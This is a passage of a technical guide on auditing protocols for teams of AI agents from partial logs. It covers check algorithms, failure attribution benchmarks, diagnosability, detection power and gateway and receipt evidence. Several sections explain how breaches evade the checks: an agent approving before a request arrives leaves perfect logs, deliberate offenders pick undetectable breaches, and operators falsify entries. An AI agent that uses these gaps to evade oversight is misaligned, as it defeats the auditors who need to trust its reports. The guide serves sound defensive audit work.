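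Mahe and colleagues show that treating any two events at different agents as interchangeable is unsafe, though doing so would be simpler. In their counterexample, each of two events could fit in two places, and only one order of matching them leads to acceptance.

The second technique is a look-ahead for each agent. At every step, the search separately compares the rest of each agent's log with that agent's part of the remaining protocol, and abandons the path if any log cannot fit. The search then rejects R2 before matching any events, because b's log alone breaks the protocol. In one family of examples, the search examines n + 4 situations without look-ahead, where n grows with the length of the logs, and always three with it.

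Look-ahead helps most with records that break the protocol. For records that follow it, look-ahead mostly adds work, because the extra comparisons succeed and the search has to continue anyway. The auditor does not know in advance which kind a record is, so Mahe and colleagues suggest running two searches in parallel and taking whichever answer comes first. Both searches use partial order reduction, but only one uses look-ahead.

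### What the speed tests cover

Mahe and colleagues measured both techniques on 100 randomly generated protocols, each with five agents and six messages. For every protocol they generated 240 permitted records of 1 to 30 events, cut each one short, and altered the shortened records in three ways. That produced about 115,000 records, including the altered ones whose failure rates appeared earlier. The tests ran on an ordinary laptop processor, and HIBOU had three seconds for each record:

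| Techniques used | Records that took more than three seconds |
|---|---|
| neither | 397 |
| partial order reduction only | 95 |
| look-ahead only | 16 |
| both | 0 |

In these runs HIBOU stopped as soon as it found one successful path. When it had to explore every path, 12 records exceeded the limit even with both techniques.

An approved purchase leaves seven events at b and p, well within the tested range. But a team of AI agents working on a larger task may exchange thousands of messages, and the benchmark has nothing that long and no protocols with dozens of agents. Random protocols may also be harder or easier than the ones people write.

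A long log is not necessarily slow to check. If the search can always find a next entry that fits in only one place, it follows a single path, with at most one step for each log entry and each agent. The search slows down when many entries could fit in several places. For example, if the auditor puts a parallel loop around the purchase and checks a whole day's log at once, each "ok" could answer any open request, and the search may have to try them all. Grouping the events by order number first avoids this, because a thousand approved purchases then become a thousand searches of seven events each instead of one search of 7,000.

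Long tasks that do not split into separate sessions remain untested. An offline check can run overnight, so the auditor can allow more than three seconds. If the search still does not finish, it gives no verdict, and the auditor should not count that as a failure.

The benchmark is also of little use for predicting how the slice check will perform. The slice check has to fill in missing events as well as match recorded ones, and *Tooling* tested it on only two protocols. Its running time depended much more on how many choices and parallel events the protocol allowed than on the length of the log. Before relying on it for a large agent workflow, an auditor should time it on test logs from the same protocol.

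## Find out what a failed check shows

A failed check proves that no permitted behaviour of the unlogged agents is consistent with the auditor's logs. Suppose the exact check fails on the logs of b and p. By the removal theorem, no log for r could then complete a multi-trace that the purchase protocol accepts. If the prefix check fails, no log for r could do so even if the logs of b and p were extended.

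It is easy to read too much into this result. It does not prove that b or p broke the protocol, only that at least one of these statements is false:

- b, r and p all followed the protocol.
- The logs of b and p are genuine, and as complete as the auditor assumed.
- Every event has the right label and belongs to this purchase.
- The written protocol permits everything its owners meant to permit.

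*Diagnosis from Scenarios* (Hélouët, Marchand and colleagues, 2014) studies a similar test, also with message sequence charts. The test checks whether any run of a model explains a partial observation, and treats the lack of an explanation as a sign of a possible attack. The paper warns that a model may only approximate the real system, so a harmless run can also lack an explanation. The paper's model describes how a system behaves, whereas the purchase protocol sets out how the agents should behave. If b does something the owners never thought of, the auditor has to ask them whether they would have allowed it.

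### Rule out the other explanations

The auditor should consider misconduct last, because the other explanations are usually easier to test and a false accusation does more harm than a delay.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A log is less complete than assumed | repeat with the prefix or slice check, and look for gaps in the entry numbers | the logs now pass, or a number is missing |
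| The events come from different purchases | compare order numbers or trace IDs | the numbers differ |
| An event has the wrong label | have a second person read the original entry, then repeat the check with the new label | the second reader disagrees and the logs now pass |
| Someone altered or invented an entry | compare the file with earlier fingerprints, and each message with the log at its other end | a fingerprint or a message does not match |
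| The protocol is wrong | show the owners the sequence of events without naming the agents | they agree that it should be allowed |
| An agent deviated | look for a second record of the same event | the record confirms it, and the other tests found nothing |

The auditor should change only one thing at a time. Similarly, *CARE* (2026), which describes how to improve customer-service agents by learning from their failures, recommends replaying the failure where possible and separately varying the model, its instructions and its tools. If investigators still can't isolate the cause, they label it "multi-cause or unknown", and an auditor may need that label too. Repeating a protocol check is easier than replaying an agent, because the same input always gives the same verdict.

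If a failed record passes after one change, that shows only that the change would be enough to explain the failure. In R3, b logged a refusal and p logged a clearance. Relabelling the refusal as "ok" makes the record pass the prefix check, but only the original message can show whether r approved the purchase.

The number of failures is also weak evidence of whether the protocol or the agents are at fault. If many unrelated agents fail in the same way, the protocol may omit an ordinary case, such as a retry. But real breaches, such as the airline agent's unconfirmed changes, can be common too.

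### Work out who broke the protocol

An agent decides what it sends but not what it receives, so the messages it sent are the best place to look for a breach. In R2, b's log is out of order because b sent "pay" without having received "ok". Nothing r did could excuse this, because b had to wait even if r never answered. The log at p is also out of order. Although p could not stop "pay" from arriving without a clearance, it did not have to answer "paid". If the logs are accurate, b and p each committed a separate breach.

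In R3, by contrast, the only message that b or p sent is b!ask, which the protocol allows. In the other two events, b received "refuse" from r and p received "clear" from r. Both agents kept to their parts, so the simplest explanation is that r sent contradictory answers. Its log would then contain r?ask, r!refuse and r!clear, a combination the protocol forbids. The failed check therefore suggests that r is at fault, even though the check had already removed r from the protocol.

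This does not prove that r is at fault. Someone may have misread an approval in b's log as a refusal, p's operator may have invented the clearance, or another program may have sent "clear" in r's name. The clearance may also belong to a different purchase. Until the auditor rules these out, for example with messages that r signed, the auditor should report only that the two logs conflict over what r sent.

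### Shorten the failure until people can read it

A "fail" verdict on a log with thousands of entries doesn't much help the owners. The auditor can narrow the failure down to a short explanation by running the check repeatedly. This resembles delta debugging, in which programmers cut down an input that crashes a program until every remaining part is needed to cause the crash. The procedure below is an inference from the theorems of Mahe and colleagues, not a method they published.

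**You can narrow a failed check to a minimal set of agents whose logs conflict.** To do this, you remove one logged agent from the protocol and the logs, then repeat the check. If it still fails, that agent stays out. If it passes, the agent goes back in. Once you have tried removing each agent, every remaining agent is necessary for the failure. With 20 logged agents, this takes 20 checks, whereas testing every pair would take 190. The removal theorem guarantees that a failure of the smaller set is also a failure of the whole record. Removing agents in a different order can lead to a different set, so it helps to try more than one order.

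The agents in the smallest conflicting set may not be the ones at fault. Mahe and colleagues give an example in which one agent may send a message to either of two others, but not to both. The sender's log shows one sending, and both receivers' logs show a receipt. Each log passes by itself. The receivers' logs still conflict when the sender's log is removed, but removing either receiver's log leaves two logs that pass together. The two receivers are therefore the smallest conflicting set, although the sender may have caused the conflict by sending the message twice and logging it once.

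**Finding the shortest failing part.** If a record fails the prefix check, any longer version of it fails too. The auditor can therefore shorten each remaining log from the end while the check still fails. Repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths finds the shortest failing length of a 1,000-entry log in about ten checks. With the exact check, cutting a complete log can itself cause a failure. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the artificial event b!end in the log as proof that b did nothing more.

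**An auditor can look for the fewest edits that make the record pass.** An edit adds, deletes or relabels one event. R3 has 34 possible single edits, and three of them make it pass the prefix check: deleting the refusal, deleting the clearance, or relabelling the refusal as "ok". The auditor can then examine the entries those edits change. If both logs are known to be complete, only deleting the clearance works, because the other two edits leave an unfinished purchase.

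The results for R2 and R3 are:

| | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest conflicting set | b alone, or p alone | b and p together |
| Shortest failing part | b!ask, b!pay; or p?pay | b!ask, b?refuse and p?clear |
| Fewest edits for the prefix check | two: add b?ok and p?clear | one, in three ways |

An explanation can also expose a fault in the protocol, as the single event p?pay does. That receipt is out of order only because the original protocol does not let "pay" overtake "clear". Under the more tolerant protocol, the shortest failing part at p is p?pay, p!paid, which is a real breach.

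A short explanation can leave out the most serious event. Suppose b's log in R4, which ends after the request, is known to be complete, and the protocol allows unanswered requests. The shortest failing part is then b!ask, b!end and p?clear. A lost "ok" from r might explain these three events, but not the payment that p received and b never logged. The auditor should also read the entries that the procedure cut off.

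The repair with the fewest edits is not necessarily the most likely explanation. Adding b?ok and p?clear repairs R2 by supplying the missing approval and clearance. Before accepting that explanation, the auditor would need evidence that two recorders each lost an entry.

### Ask a language model which agent caused the failure

Researchers have also tried to find the responsible agent automatically, usually by giving a language model the record of a failed run. In this work, a failed run is one in which the agents did not complete their task, whether or not any of them broke a protocol. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the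 failure into a success, and the responsible agent as the one that made that mistake.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Newer methods do much better, mainly by following information from one agent to the next:

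- Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, link steps that depend on each other, such as a request and its result, and then trace errors along the links.
- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result through the handoffs between agents, so that the model has less to read.
- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine selected handoffs and ask whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully.
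- Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small program to rank the steps by their wording.

Other researchers have built harder or more detailed tests. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 failures with each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

| Source | Failed runs | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
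| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,140 long runs, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 runs with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 of those runs | not reported | 27.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,228 runs with natural or injected errors | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 runs with injected errors | 85.1% | 88.5% |

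Finding the agent responsible for a failure is usually easier than finding the step, because a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). For example, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 74.1% accuracy for the agent but 32.8% for the step on the 58 Who&When runs from a hand-built team.

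The high scores in the last row are weak evidence of how well a method would perform in an audit. They come from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted an error and kept only those that then failed. Such errors may leave superficial traces. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found the right step in 86.75% of runs. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, slightly less than always choosing the last step would achieve. Guo and colleagues found that a record in one part of the benchmark revealed the inserted error in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed it before testing.

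Researchers also disagree about which agent is responsible for a failure. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes b responsible for R2 because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake, which would make p responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) handles such ambiguity by recording several experts' judgements. A protocol check can report both breaches without determining which agent is responsible.

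### Where a protocol check can narrow the search

A protocol check can help when a task fails because of a skipped approval, a message out of order or two logs that contradict each other. In a run of 156 steps, the shortest part that fails the check might contain only three or four events, and a person or a language model could focus on the messages around them. None of the methods above checks a run against a protocol that the agents' owners agreed on, so the benefit is unmeasured. Deng and colleagues use protocol rules, but a language model infers them from the run itself, so the rules may omit an approval that the agents skipped.

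The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues. In one set of runs with injected errors, their method flagged a breach in 70% of the examined handoffs into the decisive step, compared with 4% of those into earlier steps. The link was much weaker in natural failures. On Who&When, 11.9% of steps with a flagged breach were decisive, compared with 5.2% of steps without one. These breaches are a language model's judgements about the use of information, not violations of a formal protocol. Still, the results show why an auditor should not assume that the first breach caused the task to fail. Another agent may have corrected it, or it may not have affected the result.

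A protocol check cannot help if the messages follow the protocol but their content is wrong. Deng and colleagues describe a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table, but the next overlooked *Demon Slayer* and counted five films instead of six. Every message could still have followed the protocol. Someone has to read the content to find such errors, and automated attribution can suggest where to start.

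A shortlist of steps is safer than a single answer. On 126 natural failures, the three steps that Duan and colleagues ranked highest included the right one 77.8% of the time, while their first choice was right 37.5% of the time. These runs averaged fewer than nine steps, so three random choices would have included the right step about a third of the time.

Missing records make it harder to trace a failure to an agent and a step. When Chen and colleagues withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. Running the system again improved step accuracy by about three percentage points, but the purchase auditor cannot rerun r.

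These methods choose the decisive error from the recorded steps, so they can't attribute it to an agent with no log at all. Given only the logs of b and p in R3, they would have to attribute the error to b or p, even if r had sent the contradictory answers.

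## Find out what a passed check shows

By the removal theorem, a passed check proves that at least one permitted run could have produced the auditor's logs. The actual run may have been a different one.

### A permitted explanation may not be the true one

*Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* calls its slice check "optimistic" because one permitted explanation of the logs is enough for a pass, even if the agents broke the protocol while nobody was recording. The search fills gaps only with events that the protocol permits, so it can never reconstruct a breach. The explanation can also be wrong in harmless ways. In the paper's main example, the search finds a run in which two unrecorded events happen in the reverse of their real order.

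The exact and prefix checks are optimistic in the same sense, although they delete r instead of simulating it. In R1, the ordinary approved purchase, only one log for r fits the protocol: r?ask, r!ok, r!clear. To conclude from the logs that r did these three things, an auditor has to assume that r followed the protocol, which is what the auditor wanted to find out.

Other passes leave several explanations possible. Suppose b's log contains only b!ask, p's log is empty, and either log may have ended early. These logs fit both an approved purchase and a refused one. Hélouët and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes all the explanations and returns them as a new message sequence chart. The full list is worth computing after a pass because it shows how much the logs leave undecided.

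### A breach that leaves perfect logs

In record R5, the reviewer r approves the purchase before receiving the request. Perhaps its operator has set it to approve everything from b. r sends "ok" and "clear" at ten o'clock, b sends "ask" a second later, "ok" reaches b a second after that, and then "ask" reaches r. The rest of the purchase goes ahead as usual.

| Agent | R1 | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| b | b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, b?paid | the same |
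| p | p?clear, p?pay, p!paid | the same |
| r (no log available) | r?ask, r!ok, r!clear | r!ok, r!clear, r?ask |

R5 breaks the protocol at the step the arrangement is meant to protect, but the auditor receives the same two logs as in R1. So any program that passes R1 must also pass R5.

R5 is one of several such breaches. The three events at r can happen in six orders. All six can produce the same logs as R1, but the protocol permits only one. The logs would also be the same if "ask" had never reached r. If the logs are genuine and nobody impersonated r, the auditor knows that r sent "ok" to b and "clear" to p, but not whether r had the request when it sent them. That would change if "ok" had to quote something that r could learn only from the request.

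Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors with three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if the observer knows the rule holds, "false" if the observer knows it does not, and "?" otherwise. A failed check corresponds to "false", provided the protocol and the logs are right. A pass usually corresponds to "?", since R1 and R5 fit the same logs.

### Which breaches can show up in the logs

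A detectable violation is a breach that leaves logs no permitted run could have left. To make this exact, let G be the set of complete runs that the protocol permits. Let E be the set of all logs that the auditor could receive from runs in G. A run t that leaves the logs L is a detectable violation if

t ∉ G and L ∉ E

It is an undetectable violation if t ∉ G but L ∈ E. Ferrando's condition for labels has the same form. It requires that two runs that leave the same evidence have the same correct verdict, and R1 and R5 fail it because they leave the same evidence but have different correct verdicts.

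The set E depends on which agents have logs and on how complete those logs are. With r unlogged, E grows from 2 pairs of logs to 79 as the recordings become less complete, and more violations become undetectable. The theorems of Mahe and colleagues imply that the exact and prefix checks reject logs if and only if they lie outside E. These checks therefore find every detectable violation, and no other algorithm could find more from the same evidence.

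The next table sorts some possible breaches of the purchase protocol. In each case, b and p recorded all their events correctly. The last column shows the result if the auditor cannot prove that and must therefore use the prefix check.

| Breach | Detectable if the auditor knows the logs are complete | Detectable if they may have ended early |
|---|---|---|
| b pays before "ok" arrives | yes | yes |
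| p confirms a payment without "clear" | yes | yes |
| r sends "refuse" to b and "clear" to p | yes | yes |
| p takes the payment and never sends "paid" | yes | no |
| r never answers | yes | no |
| r sends "clear" before "ok" | no | no |
| r approves before "ask" arrives, as in R5 | no | no |
| r forwards the request to an outsider | no | no |

The auditor could detect the last three if it had a complete log from r. It still could not detect misconduct that complies with the protocol as written, such as p sending "paid" without moving any money.

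### Count who saw each message

For a protocol with dozens of messages, sorting every breach by hand takes a long time. A quick way to see where the evidence is thin is to count how many ends of each message fall within the logs. The purchase protocol has six messages:

| Logs available | Messages logged at both ends | At one end | At neither end |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, r and p | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| b and p | 2 | 4 | 0 |
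| b only | 0 | 5 | 1 |

With logs from b and p, only "pay" and "paid" have a record at both ends.

If p's log is missing too, no remaining log records "clear". Suppose r never sends "clear" and p accepts the payment anyway. The log at b still contains b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, b?paid, as in any approved purchase, so it passes. The auditor would have detected the breach with p's log.

The count helps the auditor choose which log to ask for next, but a zero in the last column does not guarantee that the auditor can detect a breach. In R5, the auditor has a record of at least one end of every message but still cannot detect the breach, because the order of events inside r is missing.

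### Ask before the run whether a breach would show

Engineers have a name for faults that must eventually show. A hidden fault is diagnosable if an observer is certain to learn of it within a fixed number of steps, whatever else happens in the run. Bollig credits the concept to Sampath and colleagues, who introduced it in 1995. As a formula, with e for the fault and D for the number of steps, he writes:

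G( e → X^D K P e )

The formula means that at every point in every run (G), if the fault occurs, then D steps later (X^D) the observer knows (K) that it occurred at some time in the past (P).

Three small machines from Bollig's notes show the possibilities. Each emits the signal p at every step until an internal fault occurs, and the observer sees only the signals. The first emits p once more after the fault and then r forever, so the observer learns of the fault within two steps. The second keeps emitting p forever, so the observer never finds out. The third always switches to r eventually, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed D is large enough, and an auditor whose log stops too soon will miss the fault.

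Bollig proves that if a single observer can always detect a fault within D steps, then after a fault-free run it can also be sure that nothing had gone wrong as of D steps earlier. The converse also holds. An auditor would like the same assurance from a pass. If every possible breach were diagnosable and the logs ran long enough, a pass would prove that the agents had followed the protocol.

A fault is not diagnosable within D steps exactly when two runs look the same to the observer for D steps after the fault, and only one of them contains it. The twin-machine test searches for such a pair:

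1. Describe the system as a machine with states and events, including the faults to be tested.
2. Make two copies. One may commit the fault, while the other may not.
3. Run the copies side by side. A visible event has to happen in both at once, but either copy can carry out a hidden event by itself.
4. If the copies can continue together forever after one has committed the fault, the fault is not diagnosable.

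*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019), a survey, explains that the test is practical because the combined machine grows only with the square of the original, so the test takes polynomial time. A machine with 1,000 states leads to about a million pairs of states, multiplied by a small constant. An appendix to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) adds that the standard versions usually assume the machine never stops and never runs forever without a visible event. A purchase does stop, so the auditor would model a finished purchase as repeating a visible event called "end".

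To apply the test to R5, give b and p a shared clock, so that there is one observer who sees all their events in order. The test then finds this pair:

| Faulty copy | Good copy | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| r!ok, r!clear | nothing | nothing |
| b!ask | b!ask | b!ask |
| r?ask | r?ask, r!ok, r!clear | nothing |
| b?ok, p?clear, b!pay, p?pay, p!paid, b?paid | the same six events | the same six events |
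| end, end, … | end, end, … | end, end, … |

Approval before the request is therefore not diagnosable, even with a shared clock. The check can still detect some cases. If "ok" reaches b before b has asked, b's log starts with b?ok and fails the check. But diagnosability requires detecting every case, and in R5 the answer arrived late enough to look normal.

The test needs a list of faults, which the protocol does not contain. Engineers can list the ways a pump's valve may stick, but any list of faults for an agent built on a language model is likely to be incomplete. The test can therefore prove that the check would detect particular breaches, but not that it would detect all of them. The protocol check itself needs no list of faults, because it compares the logs with permitted behaviour.

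### Why no program can answer this for every protocol

The twin-machine test assumes one observer. With separate logs from b and p, the auditor must be able to tell good runs from bad ones using all the logs together, which researchers call joint observability. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) gives the exact condition, which R1 and R5 violate: for any good run and any bad run, at least one observer's log must differ.

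Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that a program can always decide this question for one observer, but that no program can decide it in general for two or more. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) describe a setting that fits an offline audit, in which local sites send all their observations to a coordinator. They note that the question is undecidable even for regular languages, which are the sets of runs that a finite-state machine can describe. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (2026) proves that the question remains undecidable when each site sends only one symbol from a fixed list instead of its whole log.

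These results limit what an auditor can learn in advance about a protocol, but the check of a particular record still always finishes. The results also do not matter for the original purchase protocol, because it has no loops and, with a finite list of breaches, the auditor can compare every permitted run with every forbidden one. For a protocol with loops, the auditor can do the same up to a chosen number of rounds, although a confusable pair could still exist among longer runs.

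Another, easier option is to check whether each fault has at least one observer that can always detect it alone. Bollig reports that polynomial-time methods exist for this. If each fault does, an auditor with all the logs can detect them all too, because the auditor knows at least as much as any single observer. If a fault has no such observer, the auditor may still be able to detect it, because some breaches, such as the one in R3, show only when the auditor puts the logs together.

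Confirming that nothing went wrong can also require combining logs. In one of Bollig's examples, a fault always alerts one of two observers, but not always the same one. An observer who has received no alert cannot rule out a fault, because the other may have received one.

### Alter good records and count the failures

An auditor can also measure how often a check detects a breach by taking records that pass, damaging them in known ways and counting how many then fail. The share that fail is the check's detection power for that kind of damage. Programmers test their test suites in the same way, by planting small errors in a program.

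In the random-protocol benchmark of Mahe and colleagues, the prefix check detected 89% of the records with inserted events, 28% of those with swapped events and 2.7% of those with logs taken from another run. The tool was right to pass the rest, because they were still permitted beginnings of a run. *Tooling* reports the same pattern in a smaller experiment and explains why. Where a protocol allows many orders, swapping two events often produces another permitted order. A log from another run is always correct in itself, and it usually fits the other logs too, because the check compares only the names of events. The paper adds that matching the actual messages would probably expose many of these exchanges. In the purchase example, if p's operator supplies the log of a different approved purchase, the event names will all be right but the order number will be wrong, so comparing order numbers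 would expose the exchange.

Power also depends heavily on the protocol. The purchase is far stricter than the random protocols, and small enough to try every alteration of b's and p's logs in R1:

| Alteration to R1 | Exact check fails | Prefix check fails | Slice check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert one event | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| swap two events in one log | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
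| delete one event | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

All nine swaps fail the check here, compared with 28% in the benchmark, because each branch of the purchase allows each agent only one sequence of events. An auditor should therefore measure power on the protocol being audited rather than use a figure from another one.

Even so, this table overstates the check's detection power, because it covers only alterations to logs that the auditor has, and the breaches in question may be at r. A fairer test alters the full records, with all three logs, and only then removes r's log. R1 then has 12 possible swaps instead of 9. The three extra swaps are all in r's log, so none of them causes a failure, and the detection power falls to 75%.

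Editing logs can also produce records that no real run would leave, such as one where r!ok has been deleted but b still receives "ok". It is better to make a test agent break the rule, let the other agents react and record what they do. These runs take more resources, so there will be fewer of them and the estimate will be rougher. If 27 of 30 breaches fail the check, the measured power is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

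### Turn detection power into a probability

Detection power is the chance that a breach leads to a failed check. After a pass, the auditor wants to know something else: how likely it is that a breach took place anyway. That also depends on how common breaches are. Let q be the chance of a breach before the check and d the detection power. If proper purchases never fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(breach | pass) = q(1 − d) / ( q(1 − d) + 1 − q )

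Take 1,000 purchases of which 100 contain a breach, so that q is 10%. With a power of 30%, the check fails 30 of the 100 and passes the other 70. It also passes the 900 proper purchases. Of the 970 that pass, 70 contain a breach, or 7.2%. Other values of d give:

| Detection power | Breaches that pass, out of 100 | Chance of a breach after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 3% | 97 | 9.7% |
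| 30% | 70 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

If the check's power d is 3%, roughly the benchmark's figure for exchanged logs, a pass barely lowers the chance of a breach. If d is 90%, a pass lowers that chance by a factor of about nine. If d is known only to lie between 73% and 98%, the chance of a breach after a pass is between about 2.9% and 0.2%.

The starting value matters just as much, and it is usually a guess. An auditor who suspects b and starts with a 50% chance of a breach would still put it at 9% after a passed check with 90% power. The assumption that proper purchases never fail matters less. If 5% of them failed because of wrong labels or an overly strict protocol, the 7.2% would rise only to 7.6%.

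The formula can't be applied again for each further pass, because a check that misses a violation once may miss it every time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is breaking the protocol, that such an agent breaks it the same way in every purchase, and that there are ten equally likely ways to do so. The check always detects nine of them and never detects the tenth. Its average power is 90%, so one pass lowers the chance of misconduct to 1.1%. After 20 passes, the chance is still 1.1%, because the first pass ruled out the nine detectable ways and later passes provide no evidence about the tenth. Likewise, a thousand clean purchases would not show that r reads requests before it approves them.

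### Deliberate breaches are harder to detect

Random alterations resemble accidents, and the check usually catches them because a random event rarely fits where it lands. Someone who wants to break the protocol without getting caught will look for a breach that passes. The check's power against random alterations is an average over many breaches, but its power against a deliberate offender is its power against the breach that offender would choose. In the example with ten ways to misbehave, the average power is 90%, but the power is zero against an offender who knows which logs the auditor has.

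Computer scientists call this situation opacity, which Bollig describes as the dual of diagnosability. A secret event is opaque if the observer can never be sure that it has happened, because every run that contains it looks like some run that does not. Security engineers want this property for private actions such as opening a confidential file, but it is a problem for an auditor, who can never be sure that an opaque violation has happened. In the purchase, sending "clear" before "ok" is opaque because r could have sent "ok" first, whatever b and p log.

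False entries give operators even more ways to hide a breach. Suppose b's operator wants to hide a payment that r never approved, and adds b?ok to b's log. Then p's log should contain p?clear, and if r sent no clearance, the check fails. To pass the check, b's operator needs p's operator to falsify a log as well, or someone to send "clear" in r's name. If the protocol had no "clear" message, one false entry would be enough. It is therefore useful to ask how many operators would have to lie to hide each serious breach.

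Undetectable breaches can also become more common without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the operator of b adjusts the agent only when a check fails. Over time, this removes the breaches that the check can detect and leaves the others. The failure rate falls, and so does the check's power against the remaining breaches. A power figure from the first month of an audit may be much too high a year later.

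## Get evidence about agents that supply no logs

In R5, r approves a purchase before the request arrives, and no check on the logs of b and p can detect it. The auditor needs more evidence about r, but r's operator may not want to help. The auditor can therefore start with whatever asks least of r's operator:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it costs | What it still cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
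| Logs of the agents r deals with | one end of each message between them and r | nothing for r's operator | the order of events inside r; r's messages to anyone else |
| Gateway beside r | the order in which messages reach and leave r | a new component and a short delay for each message | traffic by another route; what r did with a message |
| Messages and receipts that r signs | proof that a message came from someone with r's key | signing keys and changes to r's software | messages that r never signed; their order, unless r also numbers them |
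| r's log, reduced to event labels | r's own record of the order, including messages to outsiders | some work for r's operator | whether the record is true; why r approved |
| Full access to r | prompts, instructions, tool calls and model outputs | trade secrets, personal data and much of the auditor's time | anything that r's operator kept out of the records |

The operator of b can also test r without any of these by sending it a request that company policy clearly forbids. If r approves the request, the auditor has evidence that r reviews poorly, but not about any particular past purchase.

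### Record the messages at a gateway

A gateway helps only if it is in the right place. Here is R5 as recorded from two positions:

| Time | What happens | Gateway beside r | Gateway beside b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | r sends "ok" and "clear" | ok, clear | |
| 10:00:01 | b sends "ask" | | ask |
| 10:00:02 | "ok" reaches b | | ok |
| 10:00:03 | "ask" reaches r | ask | |

The gateway beside b records the same order as b's own log, so it doesn't help. The gateway beside r gives the auditor a substitute for r's log: r!ok, r!clear, r?ask. The auditor can now leave r in the protocol and run the exact check on all twelve events. The search executes b!ask and then gets stuck because r!ok has to wait for r?ask, so R5 fails. The gateway's record distinguishes all six orders of r's three events, so all five forbidden orders fail.

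Even a gateway beside r can record messages in a different order from the one in which r sent and received them. If r sends "ok" while "ask" is still between the gateway and r, the gateway records "ask" first and the auditor misses the breach. The order of these two messages cannot cause a false alarm, because in a proper purchase "ask" has to pass the gateway before r can answer it. But "ok" and "clear" may travel over separate connections, so "clear" could reach the gateway first even if r sent "ok" first. To avoid a false alarm, the auditor would have to allow "ok" and "clear" in either order.

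In *Integrating Testing with Runtime Verification for Mission-Critical Distributed Control Systems*, Ancona, Avola and colleagues tested a railway control system. They had to preserve message order, so they sent every message through a proxy with a single queue, which released each message only after the system had acknowledged the previous one. This took about 1,200 lines of code. In a test with nine publishers, publishing a message took about 40 milliseconds with the proxy and a monitor, compared with less than 10 without them. The setup checked about 784,000 events in 90 minutes, which was fast enough for testing but too slow for running trains. Such a delay would hardly affect an AI agent that takes seconds to answer, and an offline auditor needs only the recording, not the monitor.

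Traffic that avoids the gateway is a bigger problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. In the purchase, p can close one such path by accepting "clear" only through the gateway, but nobody outside r can do the same for a private connection from r to an outsider.

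### Ask for signatures and receipts

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines agent non-repudiation, which requires a record of who performed an action, what its inputs and outputs were, and where it came in the session, kept so that nobody can later deny or change any of these unnoticed. An ordinary signature on "ok" covers the sender and the content. Such signatures would help with R3, because r could not easily deny having sent both "refuse" and "clear" if both carried its signature and the same order number. They do not show whether r had received "ask", so they would not help with R5.

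If the buyer puts a fresh random number in "ask" and r has to repeat it in "ok" and "clear", the auditor can detect four of the five forbidden orders without any log from r. Since r cannot predict the number, it cannot send a valid answer before someone has passed the request on to it. The auditor still cannot detect the order "ask", "clear", "ok", in which r has the number in time but sends its two answers in the wrong order. The number also doesn't prove that r considered the request, because a program can copy the number and approve every request.

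Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes receipts signed by the service that an agent calls. The protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token, which contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The service handles the call and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output.
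3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public append-only log.
4. The owner finds the receipt by a fingerprint of the token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

If b calls r for approval, r signs a receipt for b's owner, who can show it to the auditor without asking r's operator. The receipt links a particular request to a particular answer, but it contains only one timestamp, so it does not establish whether the request or the answer came first.

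Figuera names three further limits: an agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt, services can collude with the agent's operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. If r forwards the request to an outsider who issues no receipt, the auditor will not find out about it.

### How PeerReview makes agents accountable

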